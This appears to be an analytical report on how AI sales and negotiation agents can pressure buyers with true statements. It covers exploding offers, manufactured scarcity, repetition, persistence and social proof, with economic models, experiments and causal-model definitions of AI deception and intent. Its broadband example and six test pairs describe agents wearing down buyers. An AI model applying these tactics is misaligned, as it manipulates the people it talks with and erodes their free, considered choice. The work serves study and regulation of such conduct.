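# Honest but high-pressure persuasion by AI sales and negotiation agents

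## Truthful pressure in selling and the cases a definition must sort

Truthful pressure is influence that asserts nothing false and creates no false belief, but pushes a buyer to decide sooner, wears down their refusals or makes them afraid of standing out. Human salespeople have always been able to use it. It now also concerns AI researchers, because companies have begun to give sales work to seller agents. These are AI systems that talk or bargain with buyers and that their owners reward, instruct or train to close deals. Keeping seller agents from pressing buyers too hard requires a definition of what they must not do. That definition must still allow vigorous advocacy, which means making a one-sided, energetic case for a deal while leaving the buyer free and able to weigh it.

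An invented conversation shows the difficulty. A woman asks a broadband company's AI sales agent about a two-year contract. The agent quotes £32 a month, £6 less than she pays now. She says she wants to look at two other companies first. The agent offers to take off another £4 a month if she signs within 20 minutes. She asks whether the discount will really be gone after that. "Yes, and I can't offer it again," the agent answers, adding that 71% of similar households renewed last year and that three installation slots remain this week. She says she would rather sleep on it. "You would save £10 a month," the agent replies, "and there are 11 minutes left." She signs with four minutes left.

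Everything the agent told her was true. The company will honour the deadline, the number of slots and the percentage come from its records, and she has no mistaken belief about the contract she signed. Many readers will still feel that something went wrong before she signed, but may struggle to say which sentence was at fault. The price comparison was plain information, and the number of slots arguably was too.

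British broadband companies have mostly not gone this far. The UK telecoms regulator, Ofcom, found in *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services* that providers were generally cautious and limited what their AI systems may do. Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls* reports that an agent the company put on its phone lines in September 2026 handles routine faults, not sales. In the trade press, TechTarget's *How agentic AI modernizes outbound sales campaigns* already describes agents that contact customers, renew orders, attempt upsells and close sales with little or no human involvement.

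### Five kinds of influence

Rational persuasion influences a person's choice by offering relevant reasons, which the person weighs and may reject. A seller who offers only the reasons that favour the sale is still doing something of this kind, although selecting facts this way can raise suspicion.

The standard definition of deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. This covers more than lying, because true statements can also cause false beliefs. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a house seller who stresses to a naïve buyer that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need many within six months.

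Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018), but they disagree about what it is. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein proposes defining it as influence that fails to respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and he adds that no single definition covers every case.

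Coercion gets someone to comply by threatening to leave them worse off than some baseline if they refuse. Sunstein begins with force and extends the idea to an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. Whether pressure counts as coercion depends heavily on the baseline. The broadband customer who lets the discount lapse is worse off than if she had signed, but no worse off than before the agent mentioned it.

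A dark pattern is an interface or dialogue design that steers users towards choices they would not otherwise make. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use the newer name "deceptive design" and give the example of subscriptions that are very easy to start but much harder to cancel. Designers generally build dark patterns by hand to exploit known biases.

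### Two ways for a definition to fail

If a company or a regulator uses one of these concepts to check what seller agents do, the check can miss objectionable pressure (a false negative) or wrongly flag vigorous advocacy (a false positive). Both errors are easy to make because truthful pressure uses the same material as advocacy, often in the same words.

A check for deception alone produces false negatives, such as the broadband agent, whose every message passes. The problem lies in using deception as the whole test, which the concept isn't meant to be. The published rules for Javo, a commercial seller agent, come close to using it that way. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, which Tannenbaum's company runs on retail, travel and service websites. The rules prohibit false scarcity, false urgency, invented discounts, invented or misattributed reviews, and confirmshaming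 (wording the "no" option so that the user feels ashamed to choose it). Auditors found prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01% of Javo's turns. This is reassuring about lies, but it is little evidence about real scarcity and real urgency, which an auditor working from that list would have no reason to count. The broadband agent would pass the same audit unless someone stretched confirmshaming to cover the 71%.

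A wider definition of manipulation would catch more cases, but it would also produce false positives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and may use any of ten tactics, including nagging, guilt and the threat of her friends' disapproval. If manipulation is influence that literally bypasses reason, as hypnosis and subliminal messages are popularly thought to do, none of the ten tactics counts, because Tonya keeps thinking throughout. If manipulation is any non-rational influence, the definition also covers dressing up for a job interview and showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. Counting some emotional appeals as rational would narrow the definition, but we would then need to decide which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is nearly the question the definition was supposed to answer.

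Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in machine learning. Some researchers have proposed a cautious rule that treats all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation. That rule should miss very little manipulation, but it also covers a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn more, and such a program is useless unless it influences them. The problem is worse for seller agents, because selling requires influencing buyers and would therefore always count as manipulation.

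The definition also fails if a regulator tries to prevent false positives by exempting any statement that is true and relevant to the purchase. The exemption would protect the honest seller who mentions a deadline, but it would also protect the broadband agent's countdown.

Defining manipulation as wrongful influence avoids both errors on paper, because the definition covers every wrongful case and no innocent ones, but nobody can apply it without first deciding which cases are wrong. Most philosophers avoid such fully moralised definitions. Allen Wood, whose argument the encyclopedia quotes, wants words like "manipulation" to pick out objective facts that could then serve as reasons for condemning an act. A developer writing rules for a seller agent also needs a definition based on objective facts, for more practical reasons.

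### What changes when the seller is an AI system

A human seller could use every tactic in the broadband conversation, and the first thing a machine changes is their cost. A human caller who follows up eight times spends working hours on it and has to put up with the buyer's irritation. A seller agent does not tire, and each further message costs its owner almost nothing. Tannenbaum puts the cost of a conversation with Javo at $0.06, against $3.40 for the websites' own sales staff, and reports that about 452,000 visitors wrote to it over 153 days. He founded the company that operates Javo and claims no independent statistical review, so these are a vendor's figures. At six cents a conversation, a tactic that wins over one extra buyer in several hundred may be worth using on everyone. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents that steer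 shoppers to sponsored products. It covers two randomised studies with 2,012 participants and warns that effects of the size measured there could shift consumer demand substantially at scale.

Developers can also optimise an agent on sales, which matters more for the problem of definition. To build Javo, engineers first trained a general language model to produce the seller's next message in real commercial conversations. They then collected 190,000 pairs of seller messages from matched points in such conversations. In each pair, one message had preceded progress, meaning a stated intention to buy, a booking or a sales lead, and the other had preceded a stall or an exit. Training pushed the model towards the first kind. This comparison does not distinguish buyers who moved forward because an answer settled their doubts from those who did so because they were sick of the conversation. A further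 34,000 examples taught the model constraints, such as making no claims absent from the catalogue and offering no discounts absent from the site's policy. These constraints remove falsehoods and unauthorised offers, but they do not obviously remove pressure, since a merchant can write 20-minute discounts into the policy.

This does not show that Javo presses its buyers. Return and complaint rates were slightly lower with the agent than without it, which counts against heavy pressure, although a buyer hurried into a fair deal may neither return the product nor complain. The point is only that the training signal permits pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an algorithm that tries out variations and keeps whatever raises purchases could, without anyone intending it, settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Carroll and colleagues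 add that longer horizons give an optimised system more opportunities. A month of messages, for example, is more likely to wear a buyer down than a single message.

An AI agent's role matters as well as its technology. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) distinguishes a seller aligned with the merchant from an adviser aligned with the buyer, and examines how general-purpose assistants answer people who ask what to buy. In 279 first replies, Tannenbaum found no phrase from a short list of closing moves such as "add to cart" or "book a demo", though so narrow a list could have missed other closing language. In a small pilot, he then gave one model the same five product scenarios twice, instructing it to act first as a general assistant and then as a sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step in two of the five as an assistant and in all five as a sales representative. In both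 roles, it picked the right product clearly in three of the five. Five scenarios prove very little, but the results fit the expectation that a model told to sell will try to sell. Tannenbaum's standard for a good sales reply includes telling the buyer to purchase nothing when nothing fits.

### The six test pairs

A definition is easier to judge against fixed cases, so the table gives pairs of illustrative conversations written for this report. In each pair, one conversation looks like vigorous advocacy and a similar one looks like objectionable pressure.

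| Pair | Advocacy version | Pressure version |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A supplier's tariff ends at the end of the month, and the agent says so once. | The agent gives its own discount a life of 20 minutes, so that the buyer cannot compare. |
| Scarcity | The agent says "three installation slots left" to a buyer who needs one this week. | The agent says the same to a buyer with no such need, at the moment she hesitates. |
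| Repetition | The agent restates the main benefit once, in summing up. | The agent restates it in every reply, in place of answers. |
| Persistence | After a refusal, the agent follows up once, with new information. | After a refusal, the agent follows up eight times, with none. |
| Social proof | The agent cites the share of similar households that renewed, as evidence of quality. | The agent cites the same share to make refusing feel odd. |
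| Final offer | A negotiating agent states its true lowest price. | The agent makes that price lapse before the buyer can consult an adviser. |

In all twelve conversations, the agent says nothing false or misleading. True statements can still mislead. Sunstein's house seller deceives while saying only true things, and so does a speaker Carroll and colleagues imagine, who keeps someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The test pairs exclude such cases. The 20-minute discount really does expire, the buyer who hears about three slots does not conclude that there will never be more, and the households in the renewal figure really do resemble hers. Actual sales talk is seldom this honest, and an agent that presses hard may well distort the truth too. But since these conversations involve no deception, whatever is wrong with those in the right-hand column must be something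 else.

The pairs also differ in where that might be. In the pressure versions of Deadline and Final offer, the seller's side creates the fact that puts pressure on the buyer. Both are exploding offers, which really do lapse unless the buyer accepts before she can compare alternatives, and "this ends in 20 minutes" is true only because the company decided to make it true. The two versions of Scarcity use the same sentence and differ only in the buyer's situation and the timing, so nobody could tell them apart from the sentence alone. The two versions of Social proof likewise share a figure, but the agent uses it differently in each. In Repetition and Persistence, each message may be unobjectionable on its own, so an evaluator has to read the whole exchange. How strongly each tactic affects real buyers is a separate question for psychology and economics.

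The labels "advocacy" and "pressure" are first judgements, which a good definition may give reasons to revise, as the encyclopedia allows for Irving's tactics. Some are already open to argument. Many people would see a shop's 20-minute sale for everyone who walked in as ordinary commerce, so the label on Deadline may depend partly on the agent's aim of preventing comparison. Persistence resembles the case of someone who keeps offering rational arguments after hearing that they are unwelcome, which the encyclopedia treats as an excess of influence but apparently not as manipulation. Intuition is also a weaker guide for some pairs than for others. Irving's nagging and his warnings about what Tonya's friends will think clearly resemble Persistence and Social proof, but his ten tactics, which belong mostly to life among friends and family, include nothing close to installation slots, expiring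 tariffs or final prices.

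## How true deadlines, scarcity, repetition and social proof change a buyer's choice

A true message can influence a buyer in at least three ways. It can change what she believes about the product or about how long she can still get it. It can reduce her deliberation, by leaving her less time to think or by taking up attention she would have given to something else. Or it can make refusing difficult or unpleasant, so that she says yes without thinking any better of the product. A single sentence often works in several of these ways at once.

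Imagining two changes to the broadband conversation helps to tell the channels apart. First, suppose the customer had read the same facts about the contract in a letter a week earlier. If she would have signed then too, the facts persuaded her rather than the hurry. Second, suppose she could have left the chat without having to say no again or losing anything. If she would have left, she stayed in the real conversation to avoid another refusal or a loss.

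A deadline can inform a buyer and pressure her at the same time, so we can't separate advocacy from pressure by saying that advocacy only informs and pressure only uses the other two channels. A seller who says "The discount ends in 20 minutes" is giving her information about the cost of refusing.

### The exploding offer in numbers

Suppose an offer is worth 60 to a buyer after she has paid the price. She can check one rival's deal first, which would take time and trouble she values at 5. She knows that the rival's deal is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0.

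If the first offer stays open, she can look at the rival and come back if it disappoints her. Searching is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 75.

That is more than 60, so she searches. Now suppose the offer lapses when she leaves. If the rival disappoints her she has nothing to come back to, and searching is worth only

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = 45.

The seller's deadline means she would lose the offer if she took time to think, so taking the 60 at once is now the better choice. She expects to end up 15 worse off than with an open offer, and the seller's chance of a sale has risen from one half to certainty. Whether the 15 counts as harm depends on the baseline, which a later section discusses. She made no mistake, since she knew the offer would lapse, knew the odds at the rival, and did the arithmetic correctly.

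With an open offer, the buyer would skip the search only if the offer were worth at least 90 to her, but with a lapsing offer, 45 is enough. The deadline therefore gains sales among buyers who value the offer at between 45 and 90, and loses sales among those who value it at less than 45. Someone who values it at 30 would have searched and come back half the time, but now she leaves for good. A seller agent that could guess a buyer's valuation from her messages could use the deadline only on buyers between 45 and 90.

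The deadline also has to fall before she can finish comparing. If she can check the rival in another browser tab within the 20 minutes, the offer is effectively open and searching is worth 75 again.

In the pressure version of Final offer, the price lapses before the buyer can consult an adviser. This works slightly differently, because an adviser would tell her about the deal itself. Suppose the deal is equally likely to be worth 100 or −40 to her, and an adviser who charges 5 can tell her which. If the price holds, she pays for the advice, accepts only the good deal and expects 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. If she has to decide before she can get advice, she must choose between no deal and a gamble worth 30 on average. A buyer who goes by averages takes the gamble, and again expects 15 less than she would have without the deadline. Half of such buyers end up worse off than if they had made no deal,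 although they all knew the odds.

The broadband agent took another £4 a month off for signing quickly, which economists call a buy-now discount. The rest of its offer stayed open, which can be much better for the buyer than an exploding offer. If the seller in the earlier example keeps the offer worth 60 open and adds a discount for buying at once, searching is still worth 75 to the buyer. She therefore signs early only if the discount raises the deal's value to at least 75, which fully compensates her for giving up the search.

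The buyer loses again if the seller raises the later price to make room for the discount. Suppose the discounted deal is the one worth 60, and the deal that remains afterwards is worth 20. Searching is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 − 5 = 55, so she signs at once and is 15 worse off than if the better price had stayed open. Both sellers can truthfully say "£4 off if you sign now". They differ in whether they would have charged £32 without the tactic, and the buyer can't tell that from the conversation.

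### Search deterrence

The general theory of such tactics comes from Armstrong and Zhou (2013), in *Search Deterrence*. In their model a buyer learns on her first visit how much she values the product, but the seller cannot see this. Somewhere else there is an alternative of uncertain value *v*, which she can discover only by leaving and paying a search cost *s*. If she already holds an offer that would leave her with a surplus of *x*, the expected benefit of searching is

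S(x) = E[max(v, x)] − x,

where E stands for the average over the possible values of *v*. She searches when S(x) is greater than *s*. In the example above S(60) is 20 and *s* is 5, so she searches.

Armstrong and Zhou show that, for a given later price, a buy-now discount changes demand exactly as an equal increase in the cost of searching would. They also prove that, under a fairly mild condition on the shape of demand, some buy-now discount always earns the seller more than a single price that stays open. The same holds for a non-refundable deposit that keeps the price available.

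Exploding offers are riskier for the seller, as the example of the buyer who valued the offer at 30 shows. They raise the seller's profit when demand is concave, which roughly means that buyers with high valuations are more common than buyers with low ones. When demand is convex, the seller loses more customers who would have come back later than it gains by hurrying others into buying.

In Armstrong and Zhou's example, the buyer's value for the product and the value of the alternative are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and searching costs 1/18. The price for buying at once is 5/18, or about 0.28, under every selling rule.

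| Selling rule | Share of customers who buy without searching | Seller's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer stays open | 20% | 0.077 | 0.511 |
| Buy-now discount (later price 0.40) | about 70% | 13% higher | 2% lower |
| Deposit of 0.083 to hold the price | about half | 13% higher | about 4% lower |
| Exploding offer | all | unchanged | about 6% lower |

The average losses are small. The exploding offer gains the seller nothing here, because the extra customers who buy in a hurry exactly replace the returning customers the seller loses. The largest change is in the share of customers who never look elsewhere, which more than triples with the buy-now discount. The price they pay stays the same, so an auditor who looked only at prices would find nothing wrong.

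In a version with two competing sellers, each has a reason to deter buyers from searching elsewhere, but the results get worse when both do it. Buyers get less suitable products at higher prices, and the sellers are usually worse off than if both had left their offers open. Armstrong and Zhou's 2016 journal version likewise concludes that search deterrence matches buyers to products less well and often raises the price they pay.

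A seller can deter search even without announcing a deadline. A customer who comes back reveals that she found nothing better, so the seller is tempted to charge her more. If buyers expect this, and returning also takes some effort, the model predicts that no one will return, which makes every offer work like an exploding offer.

Armstrong and Zhou concede that it is hard to establish how often real sellers do any of this, since salespeople make such offers casually and in private, so they rely on anecdotes. The sociologist John Bone, who infiltrated two direct-selling companies, described a home improvement firm with a "first call discount" for customers who signed on the spot, and a kitchen company that asked for £50 to hold a price. The psychologist Robert Cialdini joined a vacuum cleaner operation that taught trainees to say that company policy forbade a second visit. Some of these claims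 were presumably false, but the model applies equally to true ones. It does require the seller to recognise returning customers, which a supermarket cannot do but a chat agent that sees an account number can do easily.

### Deadlines and countdowns in experiments

The calculation predicts that rational buyers will hurry. In online experiments they mostly haven't.

Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith pooled earlier results and ran new experiments for *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (2023). Limited-time promotions had made shoppers in physical shops more interested, but often had no such effect online. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, Lamberton recalls that the team varied the product and the size of the discount, but never found that adding a countdown clock to a promotion made people more willing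 to buy or willing to pay more.

In one experiment, Hmurovic and colleagues offered people 30% off a pizza. Some saw no time limit, some saw a deal for that day only, and some read that the discount was for their birthday. The time limit made people wonder about the restaurant's motives, such as whether the ingredients were about to expire or the kitchen had made too much dough. Deadlines with a reason outside the seller's control, such as Christmas, did slightly better, though according to Lamberton only on the last day. Hmurovic and colleagues do not claim that even these deadlines reliably work better than no deadline.

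In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans a paid identity-protection service through screens that used different tactics. Messages telling people to act now did not make them more likely to sign up.

Deadlines may even send buyers to a competitor, the opposite of search deterrence. *Beyond the Shelf*, a set of four experiments in *Psychology and Marketing*, compared cues about the product's own scarcity with social cues and time limits. Unlike the product cues, the social cues and time limits made shoppers more inclined to look for the same product at another shop. Shoppers also found these messages less credible and the purchase less convenient. In the last experiment, a limit on how long the shop would hold an item in the cart made people more likely to choose a rival that sold the same item at the same price.

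These findings are compatible with the model because the experiments and the model describe different situations. Lamberton stresses that looking elsewhere online takes very little effort, so shoppers can often compare offers before the deadline, which then doesn't limit their choice. The shoppers also doubted what they read, whereas the buyer in the model knows that her offer will lapse. A seller agent with a reputation for honesty might therefore gain more from a deadline than an ordinary website does, because buyers would have less reason to dismiss it. A rule that requires every deadline to be real would remove the lies, but it might also make the remaining deadlines more effective.

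The experiments are relevant to the Deadline pair. Buyers seem to distinguish a deadline with an outside cause from one the seller made up, even when the offer is the same. The supplier's end-of-month tariff deadline falls somewhere between Christmas, which has an outside cause, and the agent's 20-minute limit, which the seller made up.

### Scarcity

"Three installation slots left" is useful to a buyer who needs one this week, because she learns that waiting is risky and can weigh that risk. The same statement gives no reason to hurry to a buyer who could just as well have the work done next month. If she hurries because of it anyway, it must be influencing her by some means other than informing her about her options.

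A buyer may take scarcity as a sign that other people want the product. In *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, a meta-analysis of 416 effects from 131 studies, Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022) found that scarcity cues raised people's stated intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations on average. This means a typical person who saw a scarcity cue reported a stronger intention than about 62% of those who saw none. The effects on beliefs were larger, at 0.47 standard deviations for how good people thought the product was and 0.71 for how popular they thought it was.

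How reasonable it is to infer quality from scarcity depends on why the product is scarce. If earlier customers have taken most of the slots, the shortage is some evidence that people want the service. If the company opened only three slots, the shortage is not evidence of demand, and a buyer who infers quality from it has been misled by a true statement. That would be deception rather than truthful pressure. Armstrong and Zhou mention earlier work showing that a seller who restricts supply can start a buying "frenzy", in which people buy before they know what the product is worth to them.

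Barton and colleagues separate three sources of scarcity. Limits set by the supplier had an average effect of 0.39, time limits 0.34 and shortages due to demand 0.28, but these differences could easily be chance. The effects varied more by type of product. For practical rather than pleasurable products, supplier limits and time limits had almost no effect (−0.02 and 0.02), while demand shortages had an effect of 0.41. For purchases that people think hard about, time limits had an effect of 0.63 and demand shortages 0.08. A broadband contract is practical, and many people would think hard about it, so these figures give contradictory predictions for a broadband sale. The time-limit figures for these two kinds of purchase also rest on fewer than ten effects each.

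The overall 0.31 also calls for some caution, because 178 of the 193 effects on intention to buy came from hypothetical purchases and students made up most of the samples. The only check for publication bias was a calculation of how many unpublished null results it would take to cancel the finding. This is a weak test because it doesn't estimate how much the published average overstates the effect. However, the 15 effects from studies that were not hypothetical averaged 0.35, as did those from doctoral dissertations, which become available more easily than journal articles when they find nothing. A modest positive effect seems likely, but given what happened with countdown clocks, it is unclear how far it carries over to a real customer who can look elsewhere.

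*Dark patterns in online shopping* suggests that designers use scarcity and social proof to prompt quick, automatic thinking in place of slower, deliberate thinking. That would be the deliberation channel, which doesn't depend on beliefs about quality. It plausibly explains why a buyer who doesn't need a slot this week might still take one. But a rise in purchases could come from either less deliberation or a changed belief about quality, and a stated intention to buy doesn't show how much thinking came before it.

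### Social proof

A figure for what similar households did can be good evidence, particularly for someone who knows little about the product. *Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2009) reports a field experiment in a Chinese restaurant chain. Some tables received a list of the five most popular dishes, while others received a list of sample dishes with no mention of popularity. Demand for the popular dishes rose by about 13 to 20% when diners saw the ranking. Naming dishes without ranking them had no significant effect, so the extra orders did not come just from drawing attention to the dishes. There was modest evidence that infrequent customers responded more, as one would expect if people were learning from the list. Diners who saw the ranking also reported enjoying their meals more.

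That looks like the advocacy version of the Social proof pair. The pressure version relies on the buyer's discomfort at being unusual, and the best-known field tests come somewhat closer to it. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) tested cards in hotel bathrooms that asked guests to reuse their towels. About 35% of guests did so when the card made a standard appeal to protect the environment, and about 44% did when it said that most guests reused theirs. *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (Bohner and Schlüter, 2014) tried the comparison in German hotels and found no advantage for the message about other guests. *Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Can Reconcile Seemingly Inconsistent Results* (Scheibehenne, Jamil and Wagenmakers, 2016) pooled the hotel studies and found that together they support an effect.

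So the effect is probably real, but small enough for single studies to miss. Reusing a towel costs nothing and nobody is watching, so it is a poor model of signing a two-year contract. The identity-protection experiment is closer to a sale. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that messages about what other people were doing worked moderately well in it, and better than calls to act now. None of these studies shows how much of the effect came from learning from other people's choices and how much from not wanting to be the odd one out. That distinction is central to the Social proof pair, because its two versions use the same percentage.

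### Repetition

People tend to judge a statement truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) estimated its average size at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in their meta-analysis, *The Truth About the Truth*. Most of the experiments use trivia statements that participants cannot readily check. The usual explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

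Repetition fits awkwardly into the three channels because it changes the buyer's beliefs, as information does, but gives her no new evidence. Repeating a true statement doesn't give her a false belief about the product, but it may make her more confident in the statement than her evidence warrants. A definition of deception limited to false beliefs does not cover this effect.

Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure increased perceived truth the most, with each further exposure adding less. If that holds in sales talk, an agent that restates the main benefit once in summing up (the advocacy version of Repetition) gets most of the illusory truth effect, and restating it in every reply (the pressure version) adds little more.

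The problem with the pressure version is therefore probably that the agent repeats the benefit instead of answering questions. A buyer who asks about the cancellation fee and is told again that she would save £10 a month has used a turn of the conversation without learning the fee, and has been reminded of the saving. This effect works through the deliberation channel, and it depends on what the repeated sentence replaces.

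### Persistence and the price of saying no

Follow-ups that add no new information can still produce sales, because each one is another chance to reach the buyer when she is tired or distracted enough to give in. If each message has an independent 5% chance of doing so, eight messages will get a yes about 34% of the time.

A clear-headed buyer may also give in to repeated messages. Suppose the purchase would leave her 3 units worse off, and the time and irritation of each further refusal would leave her 0.5 units worse off. If she expects to refuse eight more messages, holding out would leave her 4 units worse off, so she does better to buy now and be left alone. As with the exploding offer, she believes nothing false and reasons correctly. An easy way to stop the messages is therefore important, because she does better to block the sender than to buy if blocking leaves her less than 3 units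 worse off. Her reasoning also depends on expecting the messages to continue, which is easy to believe when an agent can send them for almost nothing.

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) supports the idea that people will pay to avoid refusing. In this field experiment, fundraisers went door to door, and some households received a flyer beforehand giving the time of the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25%. When it included a "do not disturb" checkbox, giving fell by 28 to 42%, mostly because donations under $10 fell. Many small donors had evidently been giving because someone was standing in front of them. A chat window may exert much less of this pressure than a person on the doorstep, and a later section covers experiments with AI sellers.

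The largest effects in the identity-protection research also came with designs that made refusing harder. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, which had nearly 2,000 participants, 11.3% of the group shown a plain screen accepted the service. Acceptance was 25.8% in a second group, which saw a mild dark pattern that labelled accepting as recommended and required people to go through further options and give a reason to decline. In a third group, 41.9% accepted after seeing an aggressive version, which added pages of information that people had to sit through before they could leave.

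These figures do not measure the effect of truthful pressure alone. The aggressive version also included a confusingly worded question, so some people probably accepted without meaning to. In the second experiment, trick questions, hidden information and obstruction worked best, and only obstruction can work without confusing people or withholding information. The aggressive version also provoked a strong backlash. The mild version did not, even though it more than doubled the number of people who signed up.

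## Deception, incentive and intent in causal models of a sale

A company that wants software to check its seller agent needs definitions that leave little to the checker's judgement. Several groups of AI researchers have tried to write such definitions using causal diagrams, which show variables as nodes and draw an arrow from one node to another when the first directly affects the second. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which some nodes are decisions that an agent makes and others are utilities, the quantities it tries to maximise. A structural causal game does the same for several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Researchers add a formula for how each variable depends on the nodes pointing to it, and probabilities for chance events. They can then calculate what would have happened if one variable had been different.

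In a causal diagram of a sale, the seller agent's decision is its message, including any terms such as an expiry time. The message can affect what the buyer believes about the product, how long she has to look at rivals before the offer lapses, and how hard it is for her to refuse. These three factors roughly match the channels in the previous section. Arrows run from each factor to her decision, and from her decision to the agent's reward, which we can set at 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale. The message can affect the reward only through her decision.

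### Deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition that Ward and three co-authors developed for structural causal games. One agent deceives another about a proposition if

- it intentionally causes the other's decision,
- the other has a false belief in the proposition, and
- it does not believe the proposition itself.

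The definition of belief refers only to behaviour so that it can apply to machines. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the proposition was false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender stands its ground or retreats, and an opponent sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. A weak defender gains 1 from retreating but 2 from avoiding an attack, so it stands its ground. The opponent doesn't attack, because most defenders are strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that the defender was weak, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The weak defender has therefore deceived the opponent without asserting anything.

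Sunstein's house seller, who said only true things, also meets all three conditions for deception about whether the house will need major repairs soon. The buyer acts as though it won't, and would not have bought it if she had known it would. The seller knows it will and wants her to buy.

The test pairs exclude false beliefs, so none of the six pressure versions meets the second condition, and all six pass as honest.

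The common-law test for deceit has the same gap. According to Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), a claimant must show that someone made a representation of fact to her that they knew was false, that they intended her to act on it, and that she did so to her detriment.

The behavioural account of belief makes Scarcity harder to classify. Suppose the buyer who needs no slot this week signs at once, but would have waited if someone had shown her next month's empty calendar. She acts as though slots were running out for good, and would have acted differently on seeing that they were not, so by this definition she believes it. If asked, she might say that of course there would be more slots and she just hadn't been thinking about it. The definition does not distinguish a false belief from a true one that she failed to bring to mind, so a strict auditor would call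 this case deception. Persistence doesn't become deception in this way. A buyer who signs only to stop the messages would still sign after seeing proof that the contract was poor, so she does not count as believing that it is good.

Taken literally, the restated wording also wrongly counts some ordinary selling as deception, because it does not require the agent to have caused the false belief. Suppose a buyer wrongly thinks that her present supplier is about to raise its prices, and this affects her choice. The seller agent has no information about the supplier's plans, so it does not share her belief. If it wins the sale with a plain price comparison, it counts as having deceived her. Requiring the message to have caused the belief would fix this, but the definition would then not cover a seller who knowingly leaves a buyer's mistake uncorrected.

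### Incentive

Everitt and colleagues offer a test that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its reward by changing that variable. To check, we calculate the agent's expected reward under an optimal policy, then recalculate it with the variable set to the value it would have had under some other decision and everything else left as the optimal policy would have made it. The incentive exists if the two figures differ for every optimal policy.

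In the exploding offer from the previous section, the deadline raised the chance of a sale from one half to certainty, so the best policy earns an expected reward of 1. If we give the buyer the time she would have had with an open offer and change nothing else, the expected reward falls to 0.5. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive over her time to compare.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent can have such an incentive over a variable exactly when the diagram's arrows lead from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its utility. Checking this requires no numbers. They apply this test to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The users' opinions lie on such a path, so the system might gain from stirring up strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict.

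In the diagram of the sale, every path to the reward passes through the buyer's decision. Any seller agent whose messages can win a sale therefore has a control incentive over that decision, in both the advocacy and the pressure versions. A rule against this incentive would prohibit every sale.

The test works a little better when aimed at the buyer's time to compare, because an agent that cannot control expiry times has no incentive to change that time. But an agent that can control them has the incentive even if it never acts on it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may fail to act on an incentive because of, for example, limited data or insufficient training. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the path criterion also cannot show how strong an incentive is. A designer can use the criterion to list what an agent might profit from changing, but it cannot tell an auditor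 with a transcript whether the agent behaved badly.

### Three definitions of intent

An agent's intention is what it was trying to do, which is closer to what people object to in the broadband conversation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

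The full definition of intent compares the agent's action with a reference set of alternatives. Suppose we hold some variables at the values they take under the actual action. If one of the alternatives would then be at least as good for the agent, and no smaller set of variables would be enough, the agent intended to affect those variables. To have intended a particular outcome, it must also have considered that outcome possible and preferred it to the other possibilities. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

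As Carroll and colleagues summarise Ashton's basic definition of intent, a system intends a result if it had alternative actions, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise the definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, because requiring the best possible outcome can give strange results. They imagine a recommender system that earns its reward from viewing time. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is ideal for the system but beyond its control. Under the older definition, the system intends only the viewing that happens while users sleep. Ward and colleagues instead look for the outcomes, in particular circumstances, that gave the agent its reason for choosing one policy over another. The central condition is

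expected reward of the actual policy ≤ expected reward of an alternative policy, with the outcomes held as the actual policy would have made them.

As before, the set of outcomes must contain nothing unnecessary. A policy here is a rule for what to do in each situation.

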